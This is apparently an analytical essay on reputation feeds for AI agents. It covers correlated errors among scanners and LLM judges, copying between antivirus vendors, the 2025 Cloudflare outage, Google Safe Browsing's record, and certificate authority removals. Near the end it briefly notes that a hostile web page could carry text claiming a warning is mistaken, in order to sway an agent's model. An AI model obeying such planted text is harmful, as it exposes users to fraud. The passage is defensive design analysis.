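Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the observed rate at which every decision-maker fails the same person by the rate that independent errors would produce. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. The shared feed's ratio is 100 million, but it would be only 100 with two platforms, so an operator should report the number of excluded sites as well as the ratio.

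In one set of experiments, training several models on the same data reliably made their mistakes overlap more. Building them on the same foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it. Two services that use the same AI model may therefore make different mistakes, so an operator has to measure how much those mistakes overlap.

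A shared service can make decisions worse on average even when it is more accurate than each decision-maker's own judgment. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this in a model of algorithmic monoculture, which it defines as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Two firms take turns hiring from one pool of candidates, each using either its own ranking or a more accurate shared one. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if both used their own. When both use the shared ranking, the firm that hires second gets that ranking's second choice and loses the benefit of an independent ranking.

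This result applies when agents compete for something scarce, such as the last pumps in stock, and matters less when a good dealer can serve every buyer. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which also models a hiring market, found no grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare is a poor measure of exclusion, since the average loss was the same in both feed examples.

### Errors from a shared source

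Services that buy the same data or run the same software can share errors. Antivirus companies often license each other's engines, and *MalDICT* (2023) identified 11 products in its dataset that used BitDefender's engine to some degree.

In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files every day from August 2018 to September 2019. Of the 65 engines they compared, 16 formed five tight clusters. The six engines in the largest cluster, including BitDefender and GData, gave almost identical verdicts over time on about 98% of the files. Common ownership or licensing explained some clusters, but the engines of three separate companies, Microsoft, McAfee and Cyren, also clustered together. The other 49 engines formed no tight clusters, so VirusTotal provides many opinions, though fewer than its number of engines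 suggests.

An operator who requires several engines to agree should count related engines as one. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool for naming malware families, does this when related products give the same answer.

Language models are a newer shared source. Koc and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 issued 99.6% of the ClawScan verdicts in their dataset, so a blind spot in that model could affect nearly every skill in the registry. Adding models from other companies provides only limited protection, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

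Researchers often express this overlap as an effective number of judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that no number of models like the ones it tested would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges.

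Independent judges are only useful if they are also accurate. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8 by combining frontier models with weaker ones, but the majority vote's accuracy fell from 93.3% with the original three models to 91.5% with the combined panel. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the panel's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%.

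Asking one model repeatedly may achieve even less. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact checking and code review. Taking the majority of three answers from the same model barely reduced its losses. Repetition might help more with skill scanners, because Yang and colleagues found that the scanners' verdicts often changed between runs.

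Researchers disagree about how alike the models are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that models can fail together because a question is hard. When they adjusted for difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. But they inferred difficulty from the models' own answers, so they could not tell whether a question was hard or the models shared a blind spot.

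The excluded dealer suffers the same loss whatever caused the error, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a blind spot, a different kind of model might catch the error. If the dealer's site is unusual and hard for any model to judge, a person needs to look at it.

### Copying between vendors

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the antivirus company Kaspersky to mark it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky repeated the test around the start of 2010 with 20 harmless files, adding false detections for 10 of them. Within ten days other companies had flagged all 10, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file, according to Kaspersky's own account in Securelist, *On the way to better testing*.

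"Up to 14" is a maximum. ESET, a competitor, replied in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky accepted that aggressive heuristics, rules that flag files for looking suspicious, probably explained some of the detections. Results for the 10 files Kaspersky had not marked could have shown how many detections the heuristics explained, but its account doesn't include them.

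Kaspersky blamed magazine tests for encouraging antivirus vendors to copy each other's mistakes. Testers with hundreds of thousands of files could not check each one, so they often treated a file as malware if several products flagged it. A vendor that correctly passed a harmless file then looked worse than one that copied the mistake. Buyers would create the same incentive if they ranked skill scanners by agreement with competitors. They could reward accuracy instead by comparing each scanner's results with labels from independent reviewers.

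Researchers from Kaspersky and ESET later agreed in Securelist's *Cascading false positives* that false positives could spread from one vendor to another and that VirusTotal was not to blame. ESET recommended that vendors validate a file before adopting someone else's detection.

Copying also lets an attacker turn one false report into many. In a 2015 Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News, former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company had secretly exploited copying to harm competitors. *Kaspersky accused of creating fake malware to trip up competitors* quotes the company's reply that it had run a single experiment in 2010, with 20 harmless files, and had made it public.

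Zhu and colleagues later found that some engines often changed a verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reviews research of this kind and describes copying as widespread. Timing alone can't prove copying, because two companies may react separately to the same evidence.

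VirusTotal (2015) introduced a safeguard called "trusted source". Large software developers submit their files, and VirusTotal marks them as known. If an antivirus engine flags one of these files, VirusTotal notifies the engine's vendor and labels the copies it distributes so that other vendors can ignore the false detection. A small skill publisher would need a similar arrangement with its registry, since the scheme began with large developers.

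### Stored verdicts that outlive a correction

A verdict may be wrong for only a day. Zhu and colleagues recorded about 2.6 million changes of verdict, and 68% of them were part of brief flips in which an engine changed its verdict and soon changed it back. A registry that saved a verdict on the day it was wrong and never checked again would keep the error.

Waiting for a second engine to agree filters out most of these flips. When one detection was enough to label a file malicious, 41.6% of the files changed label at some point during the study, compared with 3.1% when two were required. A stable label can still be wrong, especially if both engines belong to the same cluster.

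Delays add up when one stored copy feeds another. Suppose a rating service clears the pump dealer, but a registry copies the service's feed once a day, a shopping platform copies the registry once a day, and the agent stores verdicts for a week. The agent could keep refusing the dealer for nine days. Each verdict should therefore include the time of the original judgement and an expiry time that copying doesn't reset.

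### Verdicts that agents pass on

An agent that can't reach a dealer may write "probable fraud" in notes that other agents read. If two of them repeat the warning, a fourth agent sees three reports, all based on one verdict from the service. The service can correct its feed, but it has no record of which agents wrote the warning down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar but more general problem, in which failures arise between organisations' agents and no single organisation's controls can reach them.

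No one seems to have measured how far reputation verdicts spread this way. A simulated prediction market suggests that agreement among agents can add little evidence even when each agent forms its own view. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they did no better than one alone.

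An agent that passes on a verdict should include the name of the service that issued it, the identifier that the service judged, and the verdict's original time and expiry. The receiving agent can then count multiple reports from the same source as one, and check with the service again before refusing a dealer.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

An error can also spread through the feed itself, without anyone misjudging a particular site. Cloudflare's bot scores depend on a file listing the traits that its model uses to recognise automated traffic. Its systems regenerate the file every few minutes and send it to the whole network. Cloudflare (2025) gives this account of the outage, with times in UTC:

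1. At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began returning duplicate rows.
2. The file normally listed about 60 traits. It now exceeded 200, the most that the traffic software could accept.
3. The network distributed the file, and the newer traffic software crashed. Visitors to customers' sites began seeing errors at 11:20 or 11:28 (the account gives both times).
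4. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute run could produce a good file or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack.
5. At 14:24 engineers stopped the creation of new files. By 14:30 they had sent an earlier, working copy to the whole network, and all services were back to normal by 17:06.

Cloudflare's products reacted in different ways.

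| Product | Behaviour during the outage | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newer traffic software | Returned errors | Visitors could not open the site |
| Older traffic software | Gave every visitor a bot score of zero | Sites that blocked bots also blocked genuine visitors |
| Access, a login service | Refused most new logins | People who had already logged in could continue |
| Email Security | Continued without one source of IP reputation | Mail arrived as usual, but spam detection was less accurate |

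Low scores mark a visitor as a bot, so when missing scores were recorded as zero, a customer's rule against bots would have caught everyone. Cloudflare wrote that customers with such rules would have seen many false positives, but did not say how many people the rules turned away. Customers on the older software whose rules ignored the score saw no effect. A missing score needs its own label, as an incomplete skill scan does, so that it isn't mistaken for a low one.

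Stored verdicts helped in one case, because people with an existing Access session did not need a new decision.

### When no verdict arrives

Failing open means proceeding without a verdict, and failing closed means stopping. An operator can choose between them by comparing their expected costs. Suppose 1% of unknown dealers are frauds, a fraud would cost the washing machine's owner 60 euros, and refusing an honest dealer would cost 2 euros in delay. Proceeding costs 0.01 × 60 = 0.60 euros on average and stopping costs 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 euros, so the agent should proceed. For a 500-euro payment, proceeding would cost 5 euros on average, which is more than the cost of stopping, so the agent should stop.

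The answer can change during an outage, because criminals may exploit the outage or even cause it. If 5% of the dealers were frauds, going ahead with even the 60-euro purchase would lose 3 euros on average, while stopping would cost 1.90 euros. Li and Hai use the same ratio of costs to set voting rules for panels of AI agents, and show that the best rule gets stricter as the cost of wrongly accepting something rises.

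Few operators will know these figures for every action, so most will need a simpler rule.

| Stakes | Can the action be undone? | Without a verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Proceed and log the missing check | Reading a dealer's page without sending personal data |
| Low | No | Proceed within a small spending limit | Paying 5 euros for a manual |
| High | Yes | Proceed only in a form the operator can reverse | Running a skill in isolation, without passwords or network access |
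| High | No | Stop and ask a person | Sending a bank transfer or patient records |

Stopping can also do permanent damage, for instance if an agent misses the deadline for renewing a prescription. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) notes that a single false alarm from an antivirus product can lead to lost data or an unavailable system. The operator should therefore also apply the table to the consequences of refusing. Browsers face a similar choice between proceeding and refusing when they can't find out whether an authority has revoked a website's certificate.

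Agents that share a default also react to an outage in the same way at the same time. If they all fail closed, honest dealers lose orders everywhere at once, and if they all switch to the same backup service, they may overload it. Recovery can cause trouble too. After Cloudflare restored the file, a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed its dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30. Agents should retry at random intervals and wait longer after each failure.

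### Expiry times and staged releases

A short expiry time for verdicts removes errors quickly but leaves agents without verdicts soon after a service goes down. Using two time limits reduces this conflict. For example, an agent could request a fresh verdict every hour but keep using the old one for up to 24 hours if the service doesn't respond. High-stakes actions need a shorter second limit.

In a staged release, a service sends each update to a small share of its users and checks the results before sending it to the rest. With stages of 1%, 10% and 100%, and ten minutes between them, most agents would receive a new warning 20 minutes late. Cloudflare distributes its file rapidly because attackers change tactics quickly, and so do fraudsters. A service could send urgent warnings about single sites immediately and stage anything that changes the file's structure or affects many entries.

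Cloudflare's bad file would probably have failed at the 1% stage, because it crashed the newer software as soon as it was read. Automatic checks before release can catch other faults by rejecting a file that is much larger than the last one or that flags any of a set of known harmless sites. The second check would have caught the January 2009 error that made Google warn against every site. Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as customers' input and to add more switches for turning features off worldwide, but its list of fixes did not include staged releases for this file.

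A staged release won't catch a wrong verdict on one small dealer, because blocking that dealer barely affects the totals the service monitors. The dealer still needs a way to report the error.

### Last known good copies and rollback drills

A service or operator should keep several earlier versions of each feed and record which ones worked. Restoring an earlier version loses the latest warnings and brings back false positives that the service has since corrected. The operator can remove those false positives by keeping corrections in a separate list and applying them after every rollback.

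A drill shows whether the arrangements work:

1. Tell every partner that receives the feed about the test, then list a harmless domain that the operator owns as malicious.
2. Record which agents and registries block it, and how soon.
3. Withdraw the entry and time how long the last copy takes to disappear, including copies in agents' notes.
4. Disconnect the feed and check that each type of action follows the table above. Make sure no software turns a missing score into zero.
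5. Load a faulty file in a test environment, restore the last good copy, and reapply the corrections.

Partners need the warning because a false entry can have lasting effects. WeLiveSecurity noted that at least two scanners later flagged a trivial program built with the same settings as Kaspersky's test files, possibly because of the experiment.

The drill should also test diagnosis. Cloudflare's first automated alarm came at 11:31, but engineers did not focus on restoring the file until 13:37. They then had it in place within an hour. An operator can practise diagnosis by having one team break part of a test feed without telling the responders which part.

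After a real outage, someone should also review the emergency changes. Krebs on Security (2025) suggested asking whether staff had set up new services or accounts "just for now", and whether anyone planned to remove them. An agent that started skipping a check during an outage may still be skipping it months later.

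## Adding and removing entries: the record of Google Safe Browsing

Google has been adding sites to its Safe Browsing blocklist, and removing them, since 2005. The service first warned people about phishing, and Google extended it to malware in 2006 and unwanted software in 2014. The main browsers use the list, as do Gmail, Android and Google's search and advertising businesses. Anyone planning a similar feed for agents can learn from how entries got onto this list, how long they stayed and who noticed the mistakes.

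### How a browser checks an address

If a browser sent Google every address in full, Google would see everything its user reads. Safe Browsing normally avoids this by sending a fragment of a hash, and only when needed. Google's *Local List Mode* describes the older form of the check, which relies on a list stored on the device:

1. The browser rewrites the address in a standard form, so that different ways of writing the same address give the same result.
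2. It makes shorter variants by dropping parts of the host name and path. According to Google's *URLs and Hashing*, there can be up to five versions of the host and six of the path, or 30 combinations.
3. It computes a 32-byte hash of each variant and takes the first four bytes, called the prefix.
4. It looks for each prefix in the stored list. If none is there, the page loads and Google receives nothing.
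5. If a prefix matches, the browser sends it to Google, which returns the full hash of every known threat that starts with those four bytes.
6. If one of these is identical to a full hash from step 3, the browser shows a warning.

The last two steps are necessary because there are only about 4.3 billion possible four-byte prefixes. If the stored list held a million of them, about one in 4,300 harmless variants would match by accident.

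The variants let one entry cover many pages. For the page shop.pumps.example/parts/drain.html, the browser checks six variants, from the full address down to pumps.example/. An entry for the shortest one triggers a warning on every page of every subdomain. This saves a lot of space. When Google began merging phishing entries by domain in January 2008, the list shrank from 206,000 sites to 13,000, according to its log of changes. But one bad page can also cause warnings on harmless pages that share its domain.

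### What real-time checks changed

Browsers updated their stored lists every 30 to 60 minutes, but by March 2024 most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes (Google, 2024). Chrome's standard mode therefore began checking a list on Google's server. *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* (Li and Bawa, 2024) predicted that this would block 25% more phishing attempts.

To avoid asking the server about every page, the browser also stores hashes of sites that are probably harmless, which Google calls the Global Cache. If an address is in this cache, the browser checks only its stored threat list. Otherwise it sends the prefixes to the server, even if the stored list has no match. Google calls this "check-by-default". An unknown site still opens unless the server returns a matching threat, so the cache isn't an allowlist.

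Google's *Real Time Mode* fails open. A browser that gets no answer from the server goes back to its stored list. If it finds a match there but can't reach the server to confirm it, the procedure returns "SAFE". This is reasonable for a browser, since the match might be accidental, but it means the software can't tell a failed check from one that found no threat.

Google's *Terms of Service* also forbid developers from warning about a site or blocking it unless they have received updated information in the past thirty minutes. This rule protects owners whose sites Google has just cleared, but it rules out the earlier suggestion that an agent keep using an old verdict for up to a day during an outage.

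### What Google can still learn

Google used to argue that a four-byte prefix hides an address among many others. Trail of Bits' *How safe browsing fails to protect user privacy* (2019) and *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing* both disputed this. By a rough calculation, about 230 pages would share each prefix if the web had a trillion pages, but the prefix of a domain's shortest variant would match fewer than 0.1 other domains on average if there were 400 million domains. Google could therefore hash the domains it already knows and usually identify the one the browser asked about.

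Real-time checks send prefixes for many more pages, so Google added a relay run by Fastly, a content delivery network. Chrome encrypts the prefixes so that only Google can read them, then sends them to Fastly. Fastly removes the user's network address before forwarding the prefixes to Google, so Google doesn't see who sent them.

Google can probably identify many of the sites people check, and roughly how often they check them, but it can't connect a check to a person unless Fastly helps. Li and Bawa go too far when they write that no one, including Google, knows which website the user is visiting.

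Developers of other software have to opt in to this protection. Google's simplest lookup method takes complete addresses, and the terms let Google use them to improve its products and share them with third parties. An agent using this method could reveal the secrets that OpenAI's link check tries to protect.

The relay may also protect a self-hosted agent less than it protects Chrome. The sample code in Google's *Safe Browsing Oblivious HTTP Gateway API* puts the developer's API key inside the encrypted request, where Google can read it. A key shared by an application's million users identifies only the application, but if the washing machine's owner registers a key for a single agent, Google can link all of that agent's lookups to each other and to the owner's account.

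### How a site gets onto the list

Google checks the pages it indexes for problems such as malicious scripts and downloads, and adds some of those pages to the list. It also uses reports from users. It buys or borrows some phishing data from outside suppliers, and in September 2012 it temporarily dropped one supplier whose data produced too many false positives.

A visitor to a listed site sees a full-page red warning. To get past it, the visitor has to open the details and find a small link. Google's *Permitted Use* requires other developers who use the list to word their warnings cautiously, with terms such as "suspected" or "possible", and to state in their product's documentation that some safe sites may be on the list by mistake.

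Rijo (2026) reports in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* that Google added a second, softer warning in October 2026 for verdicts it is less sure of. The warning appears in Enhanced Protection, an optional mode in which users share more data with Google. Rijo asks what will happen to legitimate pages that receive it. Their owners will want to know whether Google notifies them about this warning too, and whether the usual review removes it.

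The published figures measure the service's size better than its accuracy. Li and Bawa reported in 2024 that Safe Browsing assessed more than 10 billion addresses and files a day and showed more than 3 million warnings. Ackerman and Li (2025) reported in *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* that Enhanced Protection had over a billion users. Google also charted its weekly warnings, but it last updated the charts in September 2023 and archived the page in January 2025. The charts never included an error rate. Anyone can still look up a single site on Google's *Safe Browsing site status* page.

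### How a site gets off it

Google says it notifies the owner through Search Console, its free tool for website owners, every time it lists a site. The notice can help only owners who have a Search Console account and have proved that they control the site. The account shows the type of problem and usually some sample pages, though Google's *Security issues report* says the samples may be incomplete or missing.

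The owner then fixes the problem and requests a review. web.dev's *Request a review*, also published by Google, gives these times:

| Problem | Usual time for a review |
|---|---|
| Phishing | About a day |
| Malware | A few days |
| Spam added by a hacker | Up to several weeks |

If the review succeeds, browser and search warnings disappear within 72 hours. The *Security issues report* instead gives "a few days to a few weeks" even for deceptive pages, so a small shop should plan for the longer period.

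This process suits an owner whose site was actually hacked. Google asks what was wrong and how the owner fixed it, which an owner with nothing to fix cannot answer well. Google has a separate form for reporting a mistaken phishing verdict.

Some restrictions on reviews exist because criminals request them too. Google refuses further requests for 30 days from sites that switch back and forth between safe and dangerous behaviour. *Who Pays to Clear a Phishing Warning?* (Wes, 2026) cites an investigation by the security firm Infoblox that found a service offering to monitor domains and help remove warnings, starting at about $80 per domain a month. Nobody has verified that the service works, but if reviewers clear sites too readily, people will pay for help exploiting that.

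Google found that it could remove many entries without a request from the site's owner. In February 2008 it started automatically rescanning sites that hackers had compromised, and the median time on the list fell from 90 days to between 15 and 20. That May it did the same for malware sites and found that 115,000 of more than 225,000, about half the list, were no longer unsafe. In January 2012 it began to remove inactive attack sites, starting with more than 130,000 domains. A feed that relies on owners to ask for removal will probably collect outdated entries just as quickly, and few of those owners will know that they should ask.

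### Wrong entries

On 31 January 2009 Google accidentally added "/" to the list while updating it by hand. Every web address contains a slash, so Google's search engine labelled every result as potentially harmful. Martin (2009), in *Google confesses to human error*, says this lasted about 40 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009) reports that it lasted from 6:30 to 7:25 a.m. Pacific time. Both may be right if the bad file reached and left different users at different times.

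People could see at once that the warnings were absurd, and they could still type an address into the browser. An agent that discards flagged search results would have had none left, and might have told its user that no dealer stocks the pump.

In March 2013 Google found malware on the subdomains of many hosting companies and mistakenly added the companies' whole domains to its Safe Browsing list. It corrected the mistake within a day. This happened because software can't easily tell where one customer's site ends and another's begins.

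A similar problem was still causing trouble in October 2025. Immich is an open-source program for keeping photos on one's own server. Its developers test each proposed change on a temporary site with its own address under immich.cloud. Rasmussen (2025), in *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous*, recounts what happened:

1. Google judged some of the temporary sites deceptive, and browsers began to warn about the whole domain, including internal tools that had nothing to do with the test sites.
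2. The team noticed the warnings in their own browsers. They waited a few days, then learned that they needed a Google account and Search Console to request a review.
3. They explained that the sites were their own and impersonated nobody. Google cleared the domain a day or two later.
4. They created another test site, and Google flagged the domain again.

The team decided to move the test sites to a separate domain. Some users had also complained that Google was flagging their private copies of Immich, which Rasmussen describes as a wider problem for self-hosted software. Google hasn't explained its decisions. A plausible reason is that every copy of such a program shows the same login page at a different, unrelated address, as phishing sites do. It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous* first suggested that a faulty HTTPS setting was the cause,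 but a team member replied that the certificate errors appeared because the team had already stopped using those addresses.

The successful review removed the entry but did not fix whatever had caused it. For Immich, the correction held only as long as nobody opened a new test site. A service needs to record why a reviewer overturned a verdict and apply that reason to later scans of the same owner's sites.

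Immich's map server kept working throughout, even though it was on the flagged domain, because web pages load map images in the background and Safe Browsing checks only addresses that would appear in the address bar. Agents often fetch data in the background too, so a feed built for address bars may miss sources they use, whether harmful or wrongly listed.

The most notable error of 2026 affected Blogger, Google's own blogging service. TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive* reported on 6 August that Google's automated systems had labelled hundreds of blogs as malicious. It is unclear whether these labels reached the Safe Browsing list or came from Blogger's own checks. Google admitted a bug and promised a fix, but still advised owners to request reviews individually. A service that knows which release caused a batch of false entries can withdraw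 the whole batch without waiting for such requests.

### Missed threats

The best recent measurement is in *ReDence*, for which Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) built a scam detector and ran it on newly certified domains from 1 to 28 October 2026. They confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand. As soon as the detector flagged a site, an automated copy of Chrome with Enhanced Protection visited it and kept returning until a warning appeared or seven days had passed.

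Chrome warned about 16.3% of the sites at first and 33.0% within a week. Its coverage varied widely by type of scam.

| Type of scam | Flagged at first | Flagged within 7 days | Median delay in hours, if flagged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a bank or card company | 44.1% | 69.8% | 30 |
| Fake technical support | 34.2% | 58.4% | 43 |
| Investment | 13.3% | 29.0% | 78 |
| Online purchase | 12.5% | 26.7% | 96 |
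| Rental | 5.4% | 21.5% | 128 |

Nearly three quarters of online purchase scams, the type a shopping agent is most likely to meet, had no warning after a week. The main difference was between sites that steal passwords and all the others, with Chrome at first flagging 44.1% of the former and 7.9% of the latter.

Google's rivals did little better. Microsoft's SmartScreen initially detected 15.2% of the sites, and Norton's Safe Web detected 20.1%. All four products in the test together initially detected 27.5%, so an agent that consulted all four would still have missed most of these sites on the first day.

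The weekly figures may overstate the products' performance, because Kaur and colleagues reported every site to all four vendors. Google confirmed that the reports had helped it identify 83 of the sites. On the other hand, some sites were very new when first visited. Google also announced new scam detection based on its Gemini model on 20 October (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*), so Chrome may now catch more than it did for most of the test.

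The sample is also limited to what the detector could find. Google's figure of a ten-minute lifespan for most unsafe sites is hard to reconcile with these scams, well over half of which were still online after a week. Very short-lived sites may have disappeared before the detector reached them, and Google may have counted few fake shops. The faster lookup helps against very short-lived sites, but not against a shop that Google hasn't judged.

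Google also said on the day of the October announcement that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer, according to *Google says Chrome’s Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer* (Li, 2026). Before using that number, a buyer would need to know what Google compared Enhanced Protection with and which threats it counted.

Smaller lists can be much slower to add domains. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared several phishing lists with that of the APWG, an industry group. For domains that the APWG had already listed, the median delay before they also appeared on Phishing.Database was 64 days, and on Phishunt.io it was 931 days. An operator who adds a second feed for safety would benefit from checking how often it lists domains before the first feed does.

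### What an agent loses

There is a good case that Safe Browsing is not too powerful. It gives billions of people free protection that few could arrange for themselves. Its criteria are fairly narrow, covering sites that deceive visitors or distribute harmful software but not sites that are merely unpopular or expensive. Site owners can ask for a review, and visitors who disagree with a warning can click through it.

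Safe Browsing's free protection extends only partly to AI agents, because companies that sell agents can't use the free service without a separate agreement. Google directs them to a commercial product called Web Risk.

A reputation service for agents could use the same narrow criteria, but they fit agents badly. Google's definition of deception centres on pages that impersonate someone the visitor trusts. A shop that invents its own name, takes 60 euros and sends nothing may fall outside that definition, which probably explains part of the low coverage of purchase scams. Widening the criteria to cover dishonest sellers would make agents safer, but the service would then have to decide whether a shop that delivers late or refuses refunds is a fraud, and honest sellers would be exposed to many more doubtful judgements. A separate feed for sellers, with its own label and error rate, would at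 least avoid giving these judgements the credibility of a malware warning.

A review process still formally exists when agents use the list, but errors may go unnoticed. Immich's developers found the error affecting them because they and their users saw a red warning page, and everyone who searched Google on that morning in 2009 saw the mistake. When an agent silently skips a dealer, nobody sees that anything went wrong. People who clicked on bad warnings and complained did unpaid quality control for Google, and the operator of a feed for agents has to find another way to catch errors.

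The override is the biggest loss, and the new softer warning depends on it most. Letting the model decide whether to continue isn't a good substitute, because a hostile page could include text saying the warning is a mistake. The user should decide, either at the time or through a rule set in advance, and the decision should apply to one site and one task.

An agent feed should copy these parts of Safe Browsing:

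- Lookups by hash prefix through an independent relay, with no key that belongs to a single user.
- An expiry time on every reply, and automatic rescans that remove entries without waiting for the owner to ask.
- Published criteria, cautious wording and a reason for each verdict.
- A page where anyone can look up a site's status.
- Separate routes for "I have fixed it" and "you were wrong", and limits on repeated requests from sites that keep offending.

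It should add the following:

- Different replies for "checked, nothing found", "never examined" and "check failed".
- The exact scope of each entry, so that a bad subdomain doesn't condemn the whole domain unless there is evidence against its owner.
- A confidence level that software can read, with advice on which actions it justifies blocking.
- Notice to the site's published contact address, for owners who have no account with the service.
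- Daily counts of how many lookups returned a match for each site, available to its verified owner. A dealer could then see that agents are turning away.
- A short message for the agent to show its user, naming the site it skipped and the service that issued the verdict.
- Regular test results for false positives and missed threats, broken down by type of harm.
- Trials on new and self-hosted sites before each change to the detector, since these have few visitors who could report a mistake.

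## Supervising the operator: the record of certificate authorities

No outside body can remove Google as the operator of Safe Browsing, however badly it does the job, but the companies that make browsers and operating systems can stop trusting a certificate authority. Unmitigated Risk (2024) put the average gap between major cases of this at 1.23 years. Most of the evidence in these cases is public, so anyone who wants to supervise reputation services can study how the removals worked.

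### What a certificate proves

When an agent opens the pump dealer's site over an encrypted connection, it needs to know that the key at the other end belongs to the dealer and not to someone intercepting the traffic. A certificate settles this as follows:

1. The dealer generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to a certificate authority.
2. The authority checks that the dealer controls the domain, for example by asking it to put a particular file on the site.
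3. The authority signs a certificate that links the domain name to the public key until an expiry date. It usually signs with an intermediate key, which its root key has signed in turn.
4. The agent's software follows the signatures up to a root and looks for that root in its root store, the list of roots it trusts.
5. The site proves that it holds the matching private key, and the connection goes ahead.

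The authority has checked control of a domain and usually nothing else, so the fake Walmart store could have had a perfectly valid certificate.

The weak point is step 4. Unless an authority is technically restricted in what it can certify, software accepts its certificates for any site. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) points out that a malicious authority could impersonate sites that had never been its customers. *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2013) identified more than 1,800 organisations that could issue certificates. A dealer who chose a careful authority was still exposed to the careless ones. Before public logs existed, the dealer also had no good way to discover that another authority had issued a certificate in the dealer's name.

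### Who can remove an authority

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft run the main root programmes, which decide which authorities' roots go into their software. Browser makers and authorities agree on shared minimum rules in the CA/Browser Forum, and each programme adds its own. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires an authority to offer Chrome's users more value than risk, as judged by Google at its sole discretion. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a change to the list of trusted roots typically reaches users' browsers within 24 hours.

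An authority that Chrome rejects can keep signing certificates, but few site owners will want a certificate that causes most of their visitors to see an error page. The root programmes therefore hold more power than the authorities they supervise. Google also runs one of the largest authorities, so it judges its own competitors. The public evidence makes an unfair removal harder to hide, but Google still makes the final decision about Chrome.

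### The removals

In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for Google, Microsoft and others. ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, a hosting company's history of such cases, puts the number at 531, though DigiNotar's logs were too poor to establish an exact total. Someone used a certificate for Google's domains to intercept traffic in Iran, and DigiNotar's servers recorded requests from roughly 300,000 Iranian IP addresses.

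DigiNotar knew about fraudulent certificates for weeks before the public did. The attack became public because Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, so an Iranian user saw a warning. Chrome had no such list for most other sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trusted authorities within days, and the company filed for bankruptcy in September 2011.

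Comodo, another authority, survived a break-in the same year. An attacker used a partner's account to obtain nine fraudulent certificates, but Comodo quickly detected them, revoked them and told the browser makers. Honesty has mattered in later cases too. WoSign lost its place in browsers' lists of trusted authorities after Mozilla found that it had backdated certificates to get around a deadline and had hidden its purchase of another authority.

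Symantec was too big to remove in a few days. In 2015 it issued certificates for Google's domains without Google's permission. In 2017 the Chrome team said that doubts about Symantec's checks extended to at least 30,000 certificates, up from an initial 127. Symantec disputed how Google presented the number, and most of the certificates may have been harmless, but nobody could rely on the process behind them. The removal ran from March 2017 to October 2018. By the end, certificates from Symantec's old systems had stopped working, and their owners had to replace any that had not yet expired.

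Entrust lost its position as a trusted certificate authority in 2024 without suffering a break-in. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of broken rules and unmet promises to improve. The decision can't have surprised people who followed the public reports. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, described problems going back to 2020 and published only hours before Google's announcement. Apple and Mozilla set cut-off dates that fell within three weeks of Google's, according to DigiCert, which was competing for Entrust's customers.

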